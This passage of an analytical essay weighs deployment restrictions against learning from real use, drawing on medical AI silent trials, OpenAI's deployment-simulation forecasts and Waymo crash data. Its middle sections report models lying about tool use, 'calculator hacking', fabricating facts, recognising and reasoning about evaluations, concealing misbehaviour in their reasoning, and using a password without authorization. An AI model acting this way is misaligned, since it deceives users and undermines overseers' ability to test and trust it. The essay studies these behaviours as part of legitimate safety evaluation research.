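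In Gan's model, delay helps only if people use the time to learn about safety. If safety research produces no knowledge, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous system. A ban on AI therapists doesn't move any computing power into safety research, so under Gan's assumptions it would neither reduce safety knowledge much nor add to it.

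### Which assumptions can be measured

The advice in these models depends mostly on four quantities: how fast the chance of discovering a harm grows with use, how much people can discover without use, how easily they can reverse adoption, and how likely harm is to begin with. Developers could measure the first three at least roughly for ordinary failures.

A developer could estimate how discovery grows with use by listing the serious failures it found after a general release, then drawing random samples of different sizes from its usage records for that release. The share of those failures that appear in a sample of 1,000 or 100,000 uses would show how much a pilot of that size might have revealed, and would give rough values for Guerreiro and colleagues' κ and α. The estimate would overstate what pilots reveal, since pilot users are rarely a random sample of later users, and it would miss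 any failure that nobody has noticed yet. It would probably also vary a lot between kinds of failure, so a regulator deciding whether a pilot is large enough should look at the estimate for the most serious kind rather than the average.

Researchers could estimate Gans's λ, the chance that a laboratory finds the harm, by giving the original system to testers who don't know which failures occurred after release and counting how many of those failures they find. The productivity of safety research in Gan's model is much harder to measure. Researchers can count how many ordinary failures a given amount of work removes, but nobody has measured the work's effect on the probability of a catastrophe, and success with ordinary failures may be weak evidence of that effect.

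Reversibility is easier to test, because a regulator can ask a company or a hospital to switch the system off and time how long the organization takes to return to normal. Some cases are already clear. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 quickly, whereas published model weights can't be recalled. Partial reversibility also helps. In Gans's example, a planner at μ = 0.3 adopts nothing when adoption is irreversible, but should adopt at about 75% of full scale if adoption could be undone half the time.

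Nobody can measure the initial probability of harm for a system that people have never used, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Their disagreement matters more when adoption is harder to reverse. If adoption is irreversible, a planner who puts the probability at 0.2 chooses 69% adoption, while one who puts it at 0.3 chooses none. Both adopt fully if adoption is fully reversible, and they soon learn whose estimate was closer to the truth. Legislators who can't agree on how dangerous an AI therapist or a driverless truck is may therefore find it easier to agree on rules that make it possible to withdraw one.

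## What shadow mode and replayed conversations can reveal

Restricting deployment slows learning less if people can discover a system's failures without relying on it. The most direct way to try this is shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Hospitals have published dozens of these silent trials. OpenAI has built a similar method for chatbots, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an old one. Both methods catch failures that ordinary tests miss. But they reveal little about what happens once an output reaches a person, and both need records of somebody already doing the job.

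### A silent trial in Toronto

Infants with hydronephrosis have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Some recover on their own, and others need surgery. To find out which, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every few months for several years, and sometimes add painful tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict from early scans which kidneys would need surgery.

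They judged the model mainly by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The Toronto model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients and recorded its predictions without showing them to the doctors, who treated the infants as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50 on these infants' 523 kidneys. The model marked every kidney as needing surgery, including the 387 that didn't.

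The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the problem in the right kidney. Giving the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format. The original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and this difference hurt the model's performance even after the team had cropped and adjusted both sets in the same way. Converting the new scans to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91.

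The researchers had detected a failure, found its cause, fixed it and checked the fix, all without the model changing any child's treatment. Premise 4 is false for failures like this one, because people can still learn the same thing under a restriction that allows silent trials. But this failure was easy to catch. It affected every kidney, so the first few dozen infants would have revealed it. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that comparing the old and new patients beforehand could have saved the trial some time. That is probably true, but somebody would also have had to think of comparing the file formats, whereas the silent trial exposed the problem without anyone having to guess what it was.

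Even the repaired model's AUC is a poor guide to how useful it would be. In the second trial, it flagged 97% of the kidneys that went on to surgery, but also 46% of the others. Few kidneys needed surgery, so only about one flag in five was correct. Surgeons might learn to ignore such flags, or they might send more infants for painful tests to be safe. The trial couldn't show which would happen, because surgeons didn't see the flags.

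### What the published trials measured

Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues collected trials of this kind in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026). They found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 described a silent trial that met their criteria. Nearly all of these reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was wrong with the patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also included relatively little about how staff and patients would deal with the system. No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

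Hospitals could correct some of this by checking more outputs. But *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a well-run silent trial can't establish whether a system saves pathologists time, changes their decisions or helps patients.

Researchers can separately study how doctors use a system by giving them old cases to read with and without it. Yousef and colleagues describe an experiment in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 slides of lymph nodes, with nobody's care depending on their answers. They found 93.2% of the cancers with AI help and 81.2% without it, although chance could explain the difference. AI help also cut the time per slide from 129 seconds to 58. But pathologists who know they are in an experiment may check the AI's work more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift, so the result may not hold in ordinary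 use.

Wide use hasn't filled the gap either. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of medical AI after its development and found 18, of which only some monitored systems in live use. Those studies came mostly from rich countries and leaned toward radiology. They reported problems including signs of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice too readily, and extra work for staff. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices that US regulators had authorized. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered trials that followed new patients, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Hospitals could have studied how doctors respond to AI once these devices were authorized, but they mostly didn't.

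### Outcomes that nobody sees

Silent trials can also mislead about the things they seem to measure well. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, so the trial partly measured how well the model predicted the surgeons' decisions. If the model predicted that a kidney would recover and the surgeons operated anyway, the trial would record a mistake by the model. But the kidney might have recovered without surgery, and after the operation nobody can find out.

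In shadow mode, the human's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The system's decision therefore goes untested when it differs from the human's, which is when it might have changed the outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of structural heart disease. Doctors diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Human experts can't identify the disease from an ECG alone, but AI models seem able to. Such a model would be most useful for patients whose doctors never ordered an echocardiogram, but without that scan nobody knows whether those patients have the disease.

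Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 30% of the patients who get an echocardiogram have the disease, about 79% of the model's alarms among them will be correct. If only 3% of all patients with an ECG have it, about 22% of the alarms in that larger group will be correct. A silent trial that counted only patients with both tests would report the 79% figure, which would mislead a hospital that planned to use the model on every patient with an ECG.

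A hospital can fix this problem by giving echocardiograms to a random sample of the patients who would otherwise not get them. This wouldn't work for the Toronto kidneys, because no test can show what would have happened to a kidney without the operation.

Joshi and colleagues recommend another remedy, off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate how different decisions would have turned out. The basic idea is to give extra weight to cases in which the doctor did what the machine would have done. This works if doctors treated similar patients differently for reasons that either were recorded or don't affect the outcome. If every surgeon operates on a certain kind of kidney, no past case shows what would have happened if they had waited. The method therefore fails for the machine's most unusual decisions, including any that would have been better than every doctor's.

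### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The kidney model's task ends after one prediction. Other systems act many times in a row, and each action changes the situation they face next. In shadow mode, a human takes all the actions, so the test covers only situations that result from a competent person's actions.

Shadow mode can reveal an AI's mistakes, but not how it handles their consequences. In a shadow-mode trial of an AI therapist, the AI drafts a reply to everything a client says, but the client hears only the human therapist. If the AI drafts something hurtful and the human says something kinder, the trial records the mistake, but the next message the AI sees comes from a client who isn't hurt. In a real session, the AI would have to deal with a client it had just upset, which it has never had to do and may do badly.

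In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for a system that learns by imitating an expert. Let ε be the probability that the system makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations that the expert's own actions lead to. An open-loop test such as shadow mode measures ε. Over T steps, that rate would give an average of εT mistakes. They proved that when the system acts for itself, the average can be higher but can't exceed εT². The limit includes T² because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps.

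If the AI therapist makes a mistake in one reply out of a thousand (ε = 0.001) and a course of therapy takes 100 replies (T = 100), we would expect from the shadow trial εT = 0.1 bad replies per course, or one in every ten courses. The real number could be as high as εT² = 10 per course. If the first mistake ruined every reply after it, the average would be about 4.9 bad replies per course. Nine courses in ten would still have no mistakes, so most clients would notice nothing wrong, but about half of the replies in the remaining courses would be bad.

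The upper limit is a worst case, and a system that recovers well from its mistakes will stay close to εT, but a shadow trial can't show how well it recovers. The upper limit equals εT when T is 1, which is why shadow trials suit systems that read scans. The gap widens as tasks get longer. OpenAI's long-running model, which misbehaved when the company's staff tried it in 2026, works on tasks long enough for the gap to be large.

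Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later described a remedy in which the system acts and the expert tells it what it should have done in the situations it gets into. If the expert could recover from those situations, training on the corrections can bring the number of mistakes back to roughly εT. This requires the system to make real, or at least simulated, mistakes. Having a human approve each output doesn't quite meet that requirement, because the reviewer replaces the hurtful reply before the client reads it.

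### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation is roughly the chatbot equivalent of a silent trial in medical AI. The company takes a real conversation between a user and its current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After the release, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

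This avoids much of the selective labels problem, because a grader can usually tell whether a reply contains hate speech or a made-up fact without knowing what happened next. But it is still an open-loop test, because the new model writes one reply and the user never answers it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, of which eleven concerned content, such as helping with violence, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about using a tool.

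The method was good at predicting which way a rate would move. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54%). The sample is small, and three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremist content, where it had never detected misbehavior by any of the models. Those ties still count against the older test, because it couldn't detect the changes.

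The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Before looking at the results, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

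The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
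| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, so OpenAI could have known before the release that this fault was about to triple. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which the model does arithmetic through its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted, and a developer who had relied on that forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved.

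To find out where such errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed this. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

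That remaining error comes from using conversations with the old model. It includes any effect of users changing their habits and of GPT-5.4 having to continue from its own earlier replies instead of GPT-5.2's. It therefore gives a rough idea of how much an open-loop test misses in ordinary chat, which is far less than in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't show the method would hold up if a new model could do things the old one couldn't, since people would then ask it for different things.

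The audit for unfamiliar failures has had only one real success so far. When the researchers went back to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, they found that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, and an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so its detection is little evidence of how well the audit would catch a rare failure.

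OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and says the experiments couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore treats the method as a supplement to tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behavior.

### Tests that don't look like tests

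Models seldom recognize a replayed conversation as a test, so evaluation awareness is less likely than in most other tests to make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI's researchers measured it in several ways with GPT-5.2. First they showed the model complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. It said yes to at least 98.9% of the conversations from every kind of traditional test they tried. For real ChatGPT conversations the figure was 5.4%, and for replayed ones 5.1%. (Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.)

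A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. The model wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment in 26.8% of cases from a set of scheming tests, 0.018% of real conversations, and 0.007% of replayed ones. The researchers also looked for "metagaming," meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. This appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and in about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations.

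Real prompts help because the clues that a conversation is a test mostly come from whoever wrote the test. GPT-5.2's explanations often mentioned an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". A message from someone who wanted help with a real problem has no such clues, and replaying it doesn't add any.

Real prompts may lose some of this advantage as models improve and their tasks grow. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these replays. The figure was 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. So the replays were easier to recognize as tests than the ChatGPT conversations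 had been, but still much harder to recognize than tests designed from scratch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's tests, depending on how much the model reasoned.

The comparison between the two models held up reasonably well despite this problem. Astra took 34 seriously objectionable actions in the replayed tasks, such as using a password without authorization, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, the drop was 57%. But this shows only that voiced suspicion didn't explain the result. Astra may also have suspicions that it doesn't write down, since the same document reports that it controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal its misbehavior there.

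### Agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step depends on files, programs and web pages that have changed since the original session. The developer could let an unreleased model use the live versions instead, but it might then leak data or delete something, the kind of harm the developer wanted to predict without causing.

OpenAI's researchers used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools by making up the result of each command the agent ran. To test how realistic the results were, they showed a language model judge the real session and the simulated one and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator a record of the original session, a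 copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, and the simulated rates of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 came close to the real ones. In the later test with Astra, the judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, which is less convincing than 49.5%, though the judge was also a newer model.

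The simulated tools make the test partly closed-loop, since the agent now has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. But another model generates those consequences. The researchers note that the record of the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one. If an agent finds an unusual way around an obstacle, the tool responses it sees will soon be largely generated without that record to guide them, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do on a real computer.

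### Public conversations as a substitute

Most outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free use of older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. OpenAI's researchers took about 100,000 of them and had newer models write the last reply again.

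*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that forecasts from WildChat were worse than those from recent private data but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time. WildChat conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the people in them had been talking to models that didn't have this fault.

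The results were much worse for misbehavior connected with agents. In six categories of this kind that Sheahan and Carroll picked out, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. That number shouldn't be taken too literally, because they also report an average error of a factor of only 3.6 across all categories of misaligned conduct and don't explain how the two figures fit together. The results were weak for these categories because people in 2023 weren't asking chatbots to work through long tasks with tools, so their conversations contain few situations in which a model could lie about such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello.

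This suggests that during a temporary ban, old records would lose their value much faster for some uses than for others. Conversations two or three years old still gave rough forecasts for ordinary chat, but they were a poor guide wherever people had started using AI in new ways. A developer returning to a role after a five-year ban would probably find such new uses.

### Roles with no past use to replay

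Deployment simulation needs conversations between people and AI from a previous deployment, and there are none if a law has kept AI out of a role from the start. This looks like strong support for opponents of restriction, because a method that seemed to replace learning from deployment depends on it.

But the Toronto trial didn't need records of earlier AI use, because doctors were already scanning kidneys. Records of human work can often replace records of AI use. A developer could ask therapists and their clients for permission to use recorded sessions, cut each one off after the client speaks, and have an AI write the next reply for experienced therapists to judge. This would probably be legal even in Illinois, since no therapist would be using AI with a client. It would show whether the AI misses hints that a client is suicidal or gives bad advice, at least in conversations that a human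 therapist had guided up to that point.

Shadow mode and replayed conversations would show much less about whether the AI helps clients than about whether its replies are dangerous. A therapist can recognize a dangerous reply by reading it, but may not be able to tell which of two sensible replies would have done the client more good. The recording can't settle this, because it shows only what followed the human's reply. Clients may also talk to a machine in ways that recordings of human therapy don't capture. Some might admit things they would hide from a person, and others might say whatever gets the machine to agree with them.

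Developers could fill part of the gap with conversations from similar roles that remain legal. People already talk to general chatbots about their troubles, and three of OpenAI's 20 categories resemble what could go wrong in therapy: reinforcing delusions, replying unsafely about self-harm, and encouraging emotional reliance. The forecasts for all three are discouraging, because assuming no change gave a better estimate for GPT-5.4 than the simulation did. The differences were small for delusions and self-harm, but emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common when the simulation had predicted a slight fall. The published results include no explanation for this error. Reliance tends to build up over many exchanges, so a test of single replies would probably predict it badly.

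Simulated clients are another possibility. OpenAI already tests its models in long conversations about mental health with a simulated user whose messages depend on what the model has just said. No real person can get hurt in these tests. But OpenAI deliberately makes the conversations difficult and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use.

A developer could combine all of these methods to forecast how an AI therapist would behave, but under a ban nobody could check the forecast. OpenAI knows that its simulation is usually wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and was once wrong by a factor of 21, only because it released the models and counted what they did. It then used the errors to improve the simulation. A forecast for a banned role might be just as good, but a legislature couldn't tell whether the forecast's error was typical or as large as the one for calculator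 hacking.

A small pilot could check the developer's forecasts of the more common failures. The developer would first publish its forecasts, then treat a few hundred consenting clients under supervision and compare the results. If the forecasts held up, the state would have some reason to trust them for failures too rare to appear in the pilot. If they didn't, the state would learn this from the pilot's clients rather than from everyone who signed up when the ban ended.

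## How much exposure rare failures require: driverless cars

A pilot with a few hundred clients can test forecasts of common failures but reveals little about rare ones. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much use it takes to find a rare failure, and driverless cars are a good case for checking that arithmetic against experience. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes how far its cars have driven and how often they crash. The cars were already much safer than human drivers when the service was small, and their crash rate seems to have improved only modestly since. But some serious faults were discovered only after the service had grown or moved onto freeways, and the crash figures had shown no sign of them.

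### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing every time someone uses it, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. By that standard, the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible is the one for which

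(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than three tasks out of 10,000. A service that handles 500,000 tasks a week, roughly the number of rides Waymo now gives, could still have up to 150 failures a week at that rate.

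Suppose a particular failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks. It has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a pilot of 10,000 tasks (1 − 0.99999^10,000). Raising that chance to 95% would take a pilot of about 300,000 tasks. In the service with 500,000 rides a week, the failure would occur about five times a week.

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 rides first appears, on average, after 100,000 rides, whatever the size of the service. A larger service only reaches that number sooner. With 500,000 rides a week it takes a day and a half, and with 50,000 it takes two weeks. If the developer then takes two months to fix the fault and keeps operating meanwhile, the large service will have about 40 more failures and the small one about four. The small service's developer learns the same thing less than two weeks later, with far fewer people exposed to the fault. But a failure that occurs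 once in 100 million rides would take almost four years to appear in the large service and almost 40 in the small one. Beyond a moderate size, extra exposure therefore mainly helps developers find extremely rare failures.

### Proving safety and finding faults

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no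 higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

These are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. If the cars instead killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference. That would take the hundred test cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety." They recommended simulation and other tests, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

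The result strengthens Wildavsky's objection to demanding proof of safety before any use, but allowing use without that proof means testing the technology on the public for a very long time.

Learning from failures takes much less driving than proving that they are rare. A developer may need to see a fault only once or twice to fix it. Developers can also learn about dangerous faults before anyone dies, because when a safety driver takes over from the software, engineers can work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports on 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators aboard, which was enough to detect moderate to large changes in the rate of low-severity collisions. Waymo used that rate to track its progress. The rate is a useful guide to the risk of deadly collisions as long as minor ones have much the same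 causes, but it will miss a fault that causes no minor collisions.

### RAND's case against waiting

A year later, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing driverless cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The researchers varied how fast buyers would switch, how fast the cars would improve, how much people would drive, and how safe ordinary cars would become. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios they ran, and waiting never saved lives in the long term.

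In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, sales start in 2040 and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Slower learning accounts for only part of that gap. The advantage of starting early comes mostly from having many more good cars on the road later. The cars that regulators hold back become nearly perfect five years later than the others, but buyers start switching to them 20 years later, and replacing a country's cars takes decades. The early cars don't save many lives directly. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 370 a year at the 2016 level.

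Learning still affects the result because it determines how long the delay lasts. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could lead to about as many deaths as early introduction if the cars improved rapidly without wide deployment. They called such rapid improvement implausible because the cars learn from driving on different roads and in different weather, and a small test fleet accumulates miles slowly.

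They didn't recommend the 10% standard outright. Kalra thought that public anger over a crash might stop the whole industry, which could cost more lives than any of the delays, and that the best standard was probably somewhere in between. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes a similar passage from the study in favor of a middle ground. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

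### How safe Waymo was when it was small

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The company recalled 3,871 cars, nearly its whole fleet, in June 2026, and 4,488 that November.

If safety came mainly from wide use, Waymo's advantage over human drivers should have grown a great deal over this period. The table shows how many fewer injury crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's figures are cumulative, so each includes all the earlier miles.

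| Driverless miles | Period | Who made the comparison | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | To late 2023 | Waymo | 80% |
| 22 million | To mid-2024 | Waymo | 73% |
| 50 million | 2021 to 2024 | IIHS | 81% |
| 171 million | To December 2025 | Waymo | 82% |
| 271 million | To June 2026 | Waymo | 82% |

The first result comes from a study summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the second from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Both results rest on few crashes. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about five injury crashes in 7.1 million miles and about 15 in 22 million, so chance alone could explain the dip in 2024.

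The third is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers would normally report to the police. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

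Cumulative figures can hide recent progress, because old crashes stay in the total. Subtracting one edition of Waymo's data from the next gives a better idea. The cars had about 120 crashes with injuries up to December 2025, or 0.71 per million miles. They had about 60 more in the next 100 million miles, or roughly 0.6 per million. That is a fall of about 15%, but with so few crashes, chance could easily account for it. Waymo's estimate for human drivers also fell by almost a tenth between the two sets of miles, perhaps because the cars had spread to easier streets. Relative to human drivers, the improvement was only from 82% fewer crashes to about 83%. (The comparison isn't exact, because the newer edition also added Atlanta.)

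Both editions imply a total of about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, so Waymo's cars apparently had none in the latest 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate over those miles was probably below 3 per 100 million, at least 85% lower than the human rate. This doesn't show that the cars had improved, because at their earlier rate they would have had only about two such crashes in that distance, and the chance of having none was about one in six. Some crashes may also be missing from the count because Waymo had not obtained the police reports.

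It is still too early to compare death rates. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison and doesn't report deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that RAND said were required. That requirement has since dropped to about 250 million miles, based on a 2024 American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles estimated by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. But the rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths, and the national rate includes freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

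### What the flat record means

One reason for the lack of visible improvement may be that Waymo's software can't prevent many of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts every crash, whoever caused it, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

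Expansion may also hide some learning, because a company's overall crash rate can stay the same if its software improves while it takes on harder streets. Waymo says it doesn't divide its crash statistics by software version because the samples would be too small, but it could help settle the question by testing old and new versions on the same simulated situations and publishing the results. Industry-wide data are also inconclusive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incidents per mile driven in California fell between 2020 and 2024, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

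Still, Waymo seems to have passed RAND's 75% threshold, at least for injuries, when it was giving about 10,000 rides a week. So one company made the improvement that Kalra and Groves thought implausible without wide deployment. It took 14 years, but that was still well before 2040. A regulator who had required cars to be 75% safer than human drivers might therefore have delayed Waymo by only a few years.

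This is good evidence that limited pilots teach enough about common crashes. It doesn't show that a developer could do without real use, because Waymo had driven millions of miles with safety drivers before it removed them, and the first 7.1 million driverless miles were also real use. Nor does it show that every company would have done as well. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that, in early driverless operation in San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes of any kind per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers, while Cruise had about 60. A law that let every company expand at once would have let Cruise expand too, despite its higher crash rate.

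The injuries that Waymo's cars already prevent give opponents of restriction a better argument. Waymo estimates that its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles and have avoided 841 so far. A cap that kept the company small would have lost most of that benefit, even if Waymo had still learned almost as much about ordinary crashes. Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect cars, but it also says that it releases software only after establishing that the risk is acceptable.

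### Failures that come all at once

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but one event can cause many at once. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed thousands of dead lights that day, but so many asked for help at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and said it would now adapt them to its current size.

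A small pilot would almost certainly have missed this failure. Twenty cars in the same blackout would have produced only a few requests at a time, and the remote workers would have answered them promptly. The checks would then have looked like a good safeguard, which they were for a fleet of that size.

General use was not very informative either, given its volume. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles before the blackout, but only large blackouts tested for this fault, and 1,593 stops in one blackout are closer to one observation than to 1,593. The company would have learned nothing about this fault from another 100 million miles with the power on.

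Waymo could have discovered the fault without a blackout, however. The company knew how many cars it had and how many people answered their requests, so it could have simulated a citywide power failure in which every car called for help at once, and counted how many had to wait. The fault could do damage only in a large fleet, but Waymo didn't need a large fleet to find it. A cap on the fleet would have kept the jam smaller, but unless somebody ran such a simulation, the fault would still have been there when the cap was lifted.

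### Closed freeway lanes

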